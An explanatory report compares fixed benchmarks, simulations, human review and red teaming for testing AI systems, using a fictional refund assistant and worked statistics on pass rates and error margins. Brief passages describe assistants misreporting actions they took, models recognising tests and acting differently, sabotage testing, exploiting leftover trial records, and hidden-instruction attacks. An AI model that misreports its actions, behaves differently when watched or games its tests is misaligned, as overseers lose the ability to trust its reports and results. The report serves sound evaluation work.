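# Testing AI systems with fixed datasets, simulation, human review and red teaming: what each method finds and what it measures

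## What the four testing methods are

Testing an AI system means giving it inputs and judging what it does with them. Developers, the companies that buy from them and government evaluators mostly do this in four ways. They run the system on a fixed dataset of tasks, place it in a simulation, have people review its work, or have people and programs attack it, which is called red teaming. Each method is suited to finding different failures and produces a different kind of measurement. For example, a 95% pass rate on a fixed dataset can't be compared directly with a 5% attack success rate, because the first is the share of ordinary, prewritten tasks the system passed and the second is the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded.

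People in the field use testing terms differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and notes that others call the same thing a "benchmark". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that "red teaming" also has several meanings.

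### The refund assistant

This report uses the example of a fictional online shop that wants an AI assistant to handle its refunds. The assistant talks to customers in a chat window, reads their orders, applies the shop's refund policy and issues payments. Customers get the price back if they ask within 30 days of delivery, or within 90 days if the item arrived broken. No item can be refunded twice, and a member of staff handles any refund above $200. All figures about the shop and its assistant in this report are also fictional.

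The shop rents its language model from a developer, but customers will deal with a larger system. This *system under test* consists of the model, the written instructions that go with every conversation, the tools that look up orders and send money, the order data, and safeguards such as a check in the payment software that rejects any payment above the item's price. Engineers call the software that connects these parts a *harness* or *scaffold*. It passes the model its inputs, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" (a model that acts through tools over many steps) means evaluating the harness and the model together.

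### Tasks, trials and graders

A *task* is one test item with a defined input and a stated condition for success. In a task for the shop, a customer might ask on day 12 to return a $40 kettle, and the assistant succeeds if exactly one payment of $40 goes to that customer's card. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same assistant may refund the kettle in one trial and refuse in the next. This variation is one reason to run several trials per task, and according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, setting the randomness to zero does not remove it entirely. A *metric* is the rule that turns many results into one number. The simplest is the *pass rate*, the share of trials that meet the success condition.

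The *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides the result of a trial. It can look at the transcript, which is the full record of messages and tool calls, or at the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. The two may not match. An assistant can write that a refund is on its way when no payment exists, or deny doing something it has done. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four models in a simulated retail bank with rules on refunds, withdrawals and transfers, and scored them from the log of executed actions. In 26% of the violations, the assistant told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. A grader that read only the chat would have marked those cases as correct refusals.

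A pass rate means little unless the grader is reported with it, because the choice of grader can change it greatly. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models through 500 simulated customer-support scenarios and graded every conversation with a rule-based check and five model graders. GPT-5.4 passed 90.6% of the scenarios under the rule-based check, but between 33.8% and 58.6% under the model graders. The rule-based check covered only whether the right tools had run, whether the model had recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and whether the conversation had ended. The model graders also assessed whether the model had followed the procedure and whether it had claimed actions that never happened. All five ranked GPT-5.4 first, even though they disagreed widely on its pass rate.

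### Why one model gets several scores

Huyut mainly examined how results change when the model stays the same and the harness changes. Each of the four models faced the same 156 cases in five harnesses. The first looked everything up in advance and asked the model for a single decision. The second let the model call tools step by step with the bank's whole manual in view. The other three were variations on the second. One made the manual available only through a search function, another added a long, harmless customer history to the conversation, and the last required a second instance of the same model to approve each action before it took effect. For qwen3.8-flash-next, the share of correct cases ranged from 82.1% with the searchable manual to 93.6% with the reviewer, which moved it from last place among the four models to first. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, all five results were within 2 percentage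 points of each other.

Some of the causes are easy to see. With the searchable manual, violations came to 17.1% of the cases where the search missed the relevant section, against 10.3% where it found one. The reviewer brought violations down from 9.6% to 6.4% across the four models. But no harness did much for the cases built around a 14-day withdrawal window, which stayed between 67% and 71% correct in all five. A harness controls what the model sees and who checks its actions, and neither helps much if the model can't count days. (A shop with a 30-day rule should take note.)

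Other published gaps are larger. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual workflows, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in one of four harnesses and 69.8% in another, while GLM-5.1's pass rate varied by less than a percentage point across all four. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that an older Claude model scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on the same set of coding tasks. It argues that a score depends on both the model and the harness, even though scores are usually published with only the model's name.

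A good objection to these findings is that scores also change when the same test is repeated. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that almost all the harness gaps they surveyed came from a single run of each combination. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated the same combinations as a control. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating the test with the same harness. They did find real harness effects in particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. Huyut's results are also inconclusive here, because the test of whether the harness effect differs between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

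The harness often matters little but occasionally matters a lot, and nobody can tell which from the model's name. The shop therefore has to test the assistant it will run, more than once, and can't rely on the developer's published score for the bare model.

The test itself can also change the score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The grader was rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After these problems were fixed, and in a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. In another engineering post, Anthropic says that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it has not measured the effect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that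 differences in set-up and in access to the model make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

### Who chooses the inputs, and who judges

Two questions separate the four methods fairly well: who chooses the inputs, and who judges the result.

With a *fixed dataset*, the tester chooses all the inputs in advance and gives every system the same ones. CSET compares this to a student sitting an exam. The judge is usually a program that checks each result against a stored answer or success condition or, where many answers could be right, a model that applies written marking criteria. The natural measure is the pass rate. For the refund assistant, the dataset would be a file of customer requests, each with the order it concerns and the payment that should follow. Some of these requests will become *regression tests*, which are tasks the assistant already handles and the shop reruns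 after each change to check that it still can.

In a *simulation*, the tester builds a small world that generates inputs during the trial, partly in response to what the system does. The tester works with *scenarios*, situations defined by the values of chosen factors, such as what the customer wants, how patient they are and whether the payment tool is working. Often a second language model, the *simulated user*, plays the customer. The pattern for customer service comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which uses a mock shop with a database, tools and a written policy. The simulated user gets private instructions about what to ask for and talks to the system being tested. A program then compares the final database with the one state it should have reached and checks that the system told the customer the necessary facts. Simulations give pass rates too, but the measure specific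 to them is *coverage*, the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. Coverage differs from the number of scenarios, a distinction that *WM-Cov* (2026) traces through research on self-driving cars. A thousand chats about kettles inside the 30-day limit would cover very little of the shop's policy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for a coverage record that also flags the gaps, so that readers can see what remains unknown.

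In *human review*, people judge a sample of the system's completed work against a stated standard. The reviewers may be trained raters, the shop's own refund staff or outside experts. The main measure is the *approval rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers accept. It should be read alongside *inter-rater agreement*, which measures how often reviewers reach the same verdict. If two experienced refund clerks can't agree on whether a reply was acceptable, the approval rate depends heavily on which of them did the reviewing.

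In *red teaming*, a person or program acts as an opponent and chooses each input after seeing how the system responded to the last one. The tester first writes a *threat model*, which states who might attack the system, with what access and effort, and to what end. For example, a customer might seek a second refund for the same kettle, or a stranger might hide instructions in a product review that the assistant will read. The result is an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed, which means little unless the tester states what counted as one attack and how much effort the attacker could spend. The judge of success may be a program that checks for a forbidden payment, a reviewer, or the attackers themselves. In a pilot by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, while separate annotators judged the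 dialogues. The pilot counted both releasing forbidden information and withholding permitted information as failures.

### Where the methods overlap

Few real tests fit only one of these categories. τ-bench has a fixed list of 115 retail tasks, like a dataset, but the simulated customer's replies depend on what the assistant says. It is reasonable to call it a simulation as long as readers remember that the task list is fixed.

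Human review fits least well among the four methods because it is often a way of grading, with no inputs of its own. NIST designed its pilot around this separation, with one part collecting dialogues and another assessing them. The dialogues came from prewritten prompts, used to confirm claimed capabilities; from red teamers, who stressed the application; and from ordinary testers doing everyday things such as planning a meal, which showed how people use it. Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues. The ordinary testers also filled in questionnaires about the answers, so they both supplied inputs and assessed the results.

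Tests can also change category over time. Testers can add a successful attack on the refund assistant to the fixed dataset, where it becomes a regression test. Anthropic recommends doing this with failures that users report. The test is useful, but the attack no longer comes from an opponent who adapts, so passing it shows only that this particular attack no longer works. A live system may need several methods in sequence. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service assistant, which can issue refunds. Before a new version of its model takes over, the company runs it through a simulation built from the current procedures and then frozen, checks the records of those simulated conversations for errors, compares the new version with the existing service on live traffic, and has a person approve the release. Freezing the simulation turns its collection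 of cases into something like a fixed dataset.

In much writing about AI safety, *alignment* means that an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity at large would want. In human review, it has the narrower meaning of how closely the system's behaviour matches what the people judging it want. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much this way when it discusses alignment with human perspectives and values. Alignment in this narrower sense doesn't measure what goals the model has, or whether it has any. It also depends on who the judges are. If the shop's reviewers want every doubtful claim paid, an assistant that pays doubtful claims is well aligned with them, even if the finance department disagrees.

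## Choosing a method that could catch the failure

The claim that the refund assistant works is hard to test because no particular conversation would prove it false. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* advises evaluators to start with a broad concern, name an outcome that would follow from it, and then find something they can measure. The shop can treat any claim about its assistant the same way by asking what would have to happen for the claim to be wrong, and then picking a test in which that could happen.

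1. Write the claim with its limits. The shop can check "it pays the right amount on the kinds of request we had last year", but not "it is accurate".
2. Describe an event that would make the claim false, such as a payment of $60 for a $40 kettle.
3. Ask which method could bring that event about. If everyone in the test is honest, nobody in it will try to cheat.
4. Ask whether the grader could detect the event. A reviewer who reads only the chat can't see where the money went.
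5. Decide how many failures, and of what kind, the shop will accept before anyone sees a result.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing where that is feasible. It rejects a single accuracy threshold for every use, because the evidence needed depends on how severe the errors are, who suffers them and whether anyone can reverse them. If the assistant wrongly refuses a $15 refund, a clerk can correct the mistake the next day, but money sent to a stranger's card may be impossible to recover. The shop might therefore accept one wrongful refusal in 50 requests but treat a single payment to a stranger as a reason to stop.

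Some claims are much harder to test directly than these. CSET points out that evaluators don't carry out biological attacks to test for them, so they measure proxies, such as whether a model shortens the time needed to plan one. The shop can test more directly, because a wrong payment in a copy of its order database is very close to the failure it wants to prevent.

### Four claims about the refund assistant

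Suppose the support manager claims that the assistant handles known requests. The shop has years of these in its records, so it can list them with the correct payment for each, run them all, and have a program spot every wrong payment. A fixed dataset is enough to test this claim if it also contains requests the assistant should refuse. If every customer in the dataset deserves a refund, an assistant that pays everybody would get a perfect score. Anthropic ran into the same problem when it built tests for web search in its chat product. A team that only tests whether the model searches when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything.

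An engineer might claim that the assistant handles unusual combinations of conditions. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 starting situations if the test varies the time since delivery (up to 30 days, 31 to 90, or later), whether the item arrived broken, whether it cost more than $200 and whether the shop has already refunded it. Adding a payment tool that works, fails or responds late, and a customer who is clear, confused or keeps changing the story, brings the total to 216. A program could write all 216 situations into a file, but it couldn't write the confused customer's fifth message in advance, because that depends on the assistant's fourth reply. A simulation can supply that message, and it can also make the payment tool fail halfway through a refund without involving a real bank.

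"Customers and experts find its work acceptable" is two claims, and only people's judgments can disprove either. Customers can judge whether the assistant was clear and polite. Many can't tell whether it applied the policy correctly, and a customer who received $40 by mistake has little reason to complain. Refund clerks can tell, but they may accept jargon that confused the customer.

NIST's pilot shows how far ordinary testers and annotators can differ. It scored applications for risk from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. An application that was supposed to discuss TV series without spoilers scored 5.00 on the testers' own questionnaires and 3.58 on the annotators' labels. A meal planner scored lower with the testers, at 2.03, than with the annotators, at 3.56. The groups answered different questions, so the gaps aren't purely disagreement. But if the shop asks only one group, it may get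 a very different picture than it would from the other.

Finally, the shop's owner might claim that the assistant withstands people trying to cheat it. Testing this requires red teaming, in which people try to do so. A single success would disprove "nobody can get a second refund for the same item". The attempts must also match the threat model. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a tool that hides instructions in an office assistant's inputs to make it leak confidential information by email. That tool would be a poor test of whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own while working for a harmless user. Similarly, a kit designed to make chatbots produce insults would give the shop an attack success rate, but it wouldn't test whether customers can get a second refund.

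### What each method finds and misses

The table describes tendencies, and a carefully built test of any kind can do better than its row suggests.

| Method | Failures it finds well | Failures it tends to miss | Natural metric | What the metric leaves open | Cost and speed | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Wrong results on known requests; things that break after a change | Requests nobody wrote down; trouble that develops during a conversation | Pass rate | How common the tasks are in real use; how serious the failures are | Takes work to build and maintain; usually fast and cheap to rerun | High: inputs stay the same, though the system's answers vary |
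| Simulation | Odd combinations of conditions; long conversations; failing tools | Anything the builder left out of the simulated world | Coverage, alongside the pass rate | Whether the list of situations is complete or realistic | More work to build; each trial costs more than a single question | Medium: scenarios repeat, conversations differ |
| Human review | Bad tone, confusing explanations, poor judgement, mistakes in the test itself | Rare failures outside the sample; facts missing from what reviewers see | Approval rate, alongside inter-rater agreement | Whether the reviewers are right | Slow and expensive per item | Medium to low: depends on the reviewers and the standard |
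| Red teaming | Weaknesses that someone can exploit on purpose | Ordinary mistakes with honest users; attacks nobody tried | Attack success rate | How often real attackers will try; what stronger ones could do | Skilled people are slow and expensive; automated attacks are faster | Low with people; higher with saved attacks |

Because the inputs in a fixed dataset don't change, the shop can rerun it after every edit to the assistant's instructions without involving customers. Anthropic recommends automated tests of this kind as a first line of defence for the same reason. But unchanging inputs can miss the new things customers keep asking for, and Anthropic warns that automated tests create false confidence when they don't match real usage. A simple pass rate also counts every task equally, so a score of 98% could mean that the assistant misspelt some names or that it gave money away.

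A simulation contains only what its builder thought of. If the shop lists 216 situations and tests them all, its coverage is 100%, even if the list leaves out gifts. The shop also has to build a mock version of its systems and pay to run two models through conversations of many turns. The same scenario will usually produce a different conversation each time it is run.

The system may also recognise that it is in a simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied this while testing three Claude models from 2025 for attempts to sabotage research. When the institute ran real tasks through its simulation, models couldn't reliably tell the simulated versions from the original records. They could still partly recognise the invented safety-relevant scenarios, which mattered most for the test.

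People can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. A reply may be correct but insulting, or the payment stored in the dataset as correct may be wrong. But reading takes time, and Anthropic lists reviewer fatigue and uneven coverage among the drawbacks of human review. Small samples are also likely to miss rare failures. If one refund in 1,000 goes wrong and the clerks read 200 chosen at random, they have only about an 18% chance of seeing a bad one. Reviewers' mistakes also affect the approval rate. If the clerks have misunderstood the 90-day rule, they will approve an assistant that has misunderstood it in the same way.

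Red teams can design inputs to bring out a particular system's worst behaviour, which a standard benchmark can't do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But red teams may need special access and can miss whole classes of risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing doesn't mean the risk is low, since bugs often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources. The results can change significantly with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model.

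CSET adds that testers differ in expertise, and even in mood, in ways that are hard to standardise. It cites a study of planning for biological attacks in which participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. A shop that hires a better red team next year may therefore see a higher attack success rate even if its assistant hasn't changed.

Few studies directly compare several methods on the same systems, so NIST's pilot is useful here as well. NIST published results from it for three pairs of application and task.

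| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different method gave the worst score for each application. Some of this is probably due to the small scale of the pilot. The fixed sets had only three to eight prompts, and the meal planner's were demanding, asking for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for a coeliac patient. The TV application's worst score came from ordinary users only when their questionnaires were counted. On the annotators' labels alone, red teaming gave the worst score there too, by 3.75 to 3.58. NIST says that comparing one application with another isn't meaningful. But the methods can be compared within each row, and anyone who had tried only the fixed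 prompts on the travel planner would have seen almost nothing wrong with it.

### A refund paid to the wrong person

Suppose the assistant refunds the $40 kettle to a card that doesn't belong to the buyer. This could be an honest mix-up by someone who received the kettle as a gift and asked for the money on their own card. It could also be fraud by a stranger who found the order number on a discarded box.

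A fixed dataset would catch this if someone other than the buyer asked for the refund in one of its tasks, and if the grader checked who received the money. The second condition is easy to forget. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a refund assistant, meant only to illustrate different kinds of grader. The test checks that the assistant called the identity tool, that it issued a refund of no more than $100 and that the refund went through, but not who received the money. An assistant could call the identity tool, ignore a failed result and still pass, unless the payment software stopped it. The shop can add the missing check by storing the right card with each task's expected payment.

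A simulation can vary whether the person writing is the buyer, a spouse, a gift recipient or a stranger. The simulated gift recipient can also plead over several messages, which might succeed where a single request would fail. But if the builder made every simulated customer the buyer, the shop could run 10,000 conversations without the problem arising.

A clerk reviewing only the conversation might see a sympathetic reply, a clear explanation and the right amount, and approve it. If the clerk also had the payment record, they would probably notice the wrong card. A clerk might also recognise the trouble with gifts straight away, even if the written policy doesn't mention them, but only if the sample includes such a case.

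A red team has a good chance of finding the fraudulent version, because pretending to be the buyer is one of the first things a thief would try. The team may miss it if the threat model covers only customers who cheat on their own orders. It could also easily miss the honest mix-up, because gift recipients aren't attacking anyone.

Anthropic compares combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer catches what slips through another. This works only if the methods miss different failures. If the shop graded all four tests from the chat alone, all four could miss that the money went to the wrong card. To catch this failure, the shop needs at least one test in which somebody other than the buyer asks for the money and the grader checks where it went.

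### The dispute over static benchmarks

Researchers have compared AI systems on fixed datasets, or *static benchmarks*, for years, but they now disagree about how much to conclude from the scores.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, accept that benchmarks helped researchers pursue shared goals, but object to companies and governments later using the scores in decisions about releases, purchases and public policy. They think static tests are poorly suited to showing how a generative AI system will perform once people depend on it, because such a system is open-ended and people use it in many settings that its developers never specified. They cite a survey which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

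*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses three terms from earlier work on measurement that make the criticism easier to assess. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the thing it is supposed to measure, *content validity* if it covers all the relevant parts of that thing, and *external validity* if its findings hold in other settings. Bengio and colleagues describe problems of all three kinds. Models can answer some multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, without the ability the test is meant to measure. Tests written before release can't cover every way a model might fail, and researchers have bypassed safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

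Their best evidence concerns external validity. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing false beliefs. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. This weakens the case for benchmarks, because comparing two versions of a model is supposed to be their main strength. Bengio and colleagues also note that benchmarks stop separating models once most of them score near the top, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Major release decisions still depend partly on these tests.

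Defenders accept many of these faults. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, lists several more, including models trained on the test answers. But he argues that ignoring evaluations is as much a mistake as trusting them, because without them policymakers would decide with no evidence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

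Anthropic argues that a fixed set of tasks is useful because a team can repeat it on each version and track changes in error rates and costs. When a new model comes out, a team with such tests can adopt it in days instead of spending weeks checking it.

The argument from cost has limits. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models. The open models took 20,000 hours on A100 chips, which are specialised AI processors. Older language tests ran on a laptop in a few hours. The shop's own file would need an amount of computing far closer to that of the older tests, since it would test one assistant on perhaps a few hundred short tasks.

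*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Suppose one version of the assistant asks for an order number before it does anything else, and the test file contains no reply to that question. That version would fail every task, and the shop would learn only that its file suited the other version better.

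Weidinger and colleagues offer no ready-made replacement and say that red teaming and one-off audits also fall far short of systematic assessment. They want developers to improve early tests with what they learn after release. For example, if users often misunderstand code that runs correctly, developers should start testing whether the code is readable. This supports improving benchmarks as well as using other methods.

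The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, because they are judging different claims. The critics are right that a high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that an assistant will treat a particular shop's customers well. But the shop is making a narrower claim, that last week's change didn't break the refunds the assistant already handled, and a fixed file of the shop's own requests can test that better than any other method. A file that checks only payments would still miss the kind of failure described in the study of warmer models, such as the assistant starting to agree with customers' false beliefs about their rights.

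One response to leaked answers is to keep the dataset fixed but hidden. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Manheim points out that hidden tests are harder for the public and policymakers to examine. This is less of a problem for the shop, which can let its own staff and auditors inspect the dataset without publishing it.

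## Building a fixed test set and reading its pass rate

Anthropic suggests starting a fixed test set with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough to show in a small sample. The refund assistant hasn't launched, so it has no failures of its own yet. But the shop has years of complaints about refunds its clerks got wrong, and its engineers already try certain requests by hand before each update. Both can go into the test set, starting with the mistakes that hurt customers most.

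### Writing the tasks

Each task needs a success condition that leaves as little as possible to interpretation. Anthropic's standard is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict. Two refund clerks would probably agree on these:

| Customer's request | What the order record shows | Success condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a $40 kettle on day 12 | Arrived intact, no earlier refund | One payment of $40 to the buyer's card |
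| Refund a $40 kettle on day 45 | Arrived intact, no earlier refund | No payment, and the reply explains the 30-day limit |
| Refund a $40 kettle on day 20 | Arrived intact, refund paid on day 15 | No payment, and the reply mentions the earlier refund |
| Refund a $260 mixer on day 60 | Arrived broken, no earlier refund | No payment by the assistant, and a member of staff gets the case |

They might disagree about a gift recipient who wants the money on their own card. The written policy doesn't cover gifts, so the shop has to decide on a rule before it can write the task. Anthropic considers this one of the best reasons to write tasks early, since writing them shows whether the requirements are concrete enough to build from.

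The assistant should also be able to work out everything the grader will check. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some of its own tasks told the model to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

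In three of the four tasks in the table, the assistant should pay nothing. An assistant that never did anything would always meet that condition, so these tasks also require an explanation or a handover. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team behind the CORE-Bench test of reproducing research, reports that τ-bench, the simulated shop, once counted empty responses as successes. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a similar problem with BBQ, a set of questions that measures social bias. Some models got a bias score of 0, meaning no bias, because they weren't answering the questions. The team realized this only after one of BBQ's developers asked whether they were.

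The shop can guard against this by running two dummy assistants through the file, one that does nothing and one that pays everybody. If either gets a good score, the tasks are unbalanced or the grader is faulty.

Finally, each task needs a *reference solution*, a known correct result that passes the grader. For the kettle, a clerk could make the $40 payment with the assistant's own tools and run the grader on the result. If the grader rejects it, the fault is in the task or the grader. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic treats this as a probable sign that the task is broken, even if it has a reference solution.

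### Running and grading the trials

Every trial should start from a clean copy of the system's environment. Suppose the shop runs the kettle task twice on the same order database. The assistant pays $40 in the first trial. In the second, it sees that payment, correctly refuses to pay again and fails the task. Data left over from earlier trials can also raise a score. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the records of changes from earlier trials. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents how the research group runs that coding benchmark, describes blocking network access and deleting the part of each project's history that comes after the bug report, because that history contains the human programmer's fix.

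Anthropic recommends grading with programs where possible, models where the task needs more flexibility, and people mainly to check the other two. A program can count payments and compare card numbers. A model with written criteria can judge whether the assistant explained the 30-day limit clearly. Anthropic advises grading each criterion separately, letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts.

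Anthropic also prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't expect. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. But a shop should still check the few steps its policy requires, and leave the rest to the assistant. If the assistant skips the identity check, it has done something dangerous even if the customer happens to be the real buyer and the payment is right.

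Someone then has to read the transcripts of failed trials to see whether the assistant made a mistake or the grader rejected a good answer. Some passed trials are worth reading too, because when a grader is too lenient, its mistakes are recorded as passes. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of its transcripts.

### Capability tests and regression tests

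A low pass rate can be good or bad, depending on the tasks' purpose. A *capability test* measures what the system can do, so it should contain tasks that the system often fails, and the team works to raise the score. Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on regression tests, which cover what the system already handles. When the system masters a capability task, the team can move it into the regression set.

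The shop might start with a capability set of difficult requests, such as a customer returning three items from two orders, including one item that arrived broken. A 40% pass rate on this set gives the engineers failures to work on, but the same rate on the simple kettle refunds that the assistant handled correctly last week would mean they had broken something.

The pass rate on a regression set rarely stays at exactly 100%, even when nothing has changed. If the assistant gets each of 200 tasks right 99.5% of the time, only about 37% of runs (0.995²⁰⁰) would have no failures. The engineers should therefore rerun a failed task several times before blaming their latest edit. The exception is a failure the shop has decided never to accept, such as a payment to a stranger. Even one in 200 trials is unacceptable, no matter how many reruns succeed.

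### The margin of error

Suppose the file has grown to 200 tasks, and the assistant passes 176 of them with one trial each, a pass rate of 88%. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different rate. The *standard error* estimates how large such differences tend to be.

A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass. The average of n independent results has that variance divided by n, and the standard error is its square root:

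SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.88 × 0.12/200) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, on either side of the measured pass rate, from about 83.5% to 92.5%. If the shop repeated the exercise many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. With only 30 tasks and a similar pass rate, the margin would be about 12 points, so the test could detect a disastrous edit but not a modest improvement. Large benchmarks have noticeable margins too. The leaderboard for Scale AI's coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* gives a 95% margin for each score, which is about 3.6 points for a score of 60% on its 730 problems.

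This calculation assumes, as Miller (2024) states in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, that the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The shop's tasks come partly from complaints, which aren't a random draw from ordinary requests, so the 88% doesn't estimate the share of customers who will get the right refund. To estimate that, the shop would need a separate random sample of last year's requests.

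The formula also fails at extreme pass rates. If the assistant passed all 200 tasks, the standard error would be zero, even though 200 successes can't prove that it never fails. Such results need a different calculation. No interval accounts for a grader that makes the same mistake every time, because its results are consistent but wrong.

Published margins of error are also often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing, who found that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

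### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

The engineers now rewrite the assistant's instructions, and the new version passes 180 of the 200 tasks. That is 90%, a gain of 2 points. The obvious way to find the margin is to combine the two standard errors:

√(0.88 × 0.12/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/200) ≈ 0.031

The 95% margin is then about 6.1 points, calculated as if the two versions had run on different sets of tasks. They ran on the same set, so the shop can compare them task by task. The new version passed 10 tasks that the old one had failed and failed 6 that the old one had passed. The other 184 results didn't change.

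In this *paired comparison*, each task gets a score of +1 if the new version fixed it, −1 if it broke it and 0 if nothing changed. The average is (10 − 6)/200, the same 2 points. The average squared score is 16/200, or 0.08. Subtracting the square of the average gives a variance of 0.0796, so the standard error is:

√(0.0796/200) ≈ 0.020

The 95% margin is now about 3.9 points. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for both versions and others are easy for both. This variation in difficulty makes each pass rate less certain, but it cancels out when the shop subtracts one version's result from the other's. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty and recommends it wherever two models have answered the same questions.

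Even so, the interval runs from about −1.9 to +5.9 points, so the shop can't tell whether the new version is better. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference of a given size. If the same share of results changed, the shop would need about 1,560 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

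A shop with 200 tasks can learn more from the 16 whose results changed than from the average. Some will have changed by chance, since 16 is only 8% of the tasks and 13% of results changed in Liu and Han's control runs. The engineers can rerun each of the 16 tasks several times with both versions. They should count only the new trials, because they used the old ones to pick the tasks. If the new version keeps failing the task about a customer who has already had a refund, the shop has enough reason to reject it despite a 2-point gain.

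The comparison works only if nothing else changes between the runs. Anthropic found that trivial edits to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, could shift accuracy by about 5%. One edit was to label the options (1) instead of (A).

### Repeating the same task

*evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for analysing test results, warns that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. If the shop runs more trials to reduce this uncertainty, the simple formula gives too small a margin, because the results aren't independent. For example, if it runs each of its 200 tasks five times and gets 880 passes in 1,000 results, the formula gives a margin of only 2 points.

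Five trials of the kettle task share the same wording, order record and grader, so anything in the task that confuses the assistant will probably confuse it all five times. In the extreme case, the assistant passes some tasks every time and fails the others every time. The shop would then learn nothing more about other requests from the extra 800 trials, and the margin would still be 4.5 points. The correct method is to average the five results for each task and calculate the standard error from the spread of those 200 averages.

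Miller separates two sources of uncertainty, which explains how much repetition can help. One is the difference in difficulty between tasks. The other is the randomness in the system's answers to a given task. With K trials per task, the variance of the overall score is:

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task/K)/n

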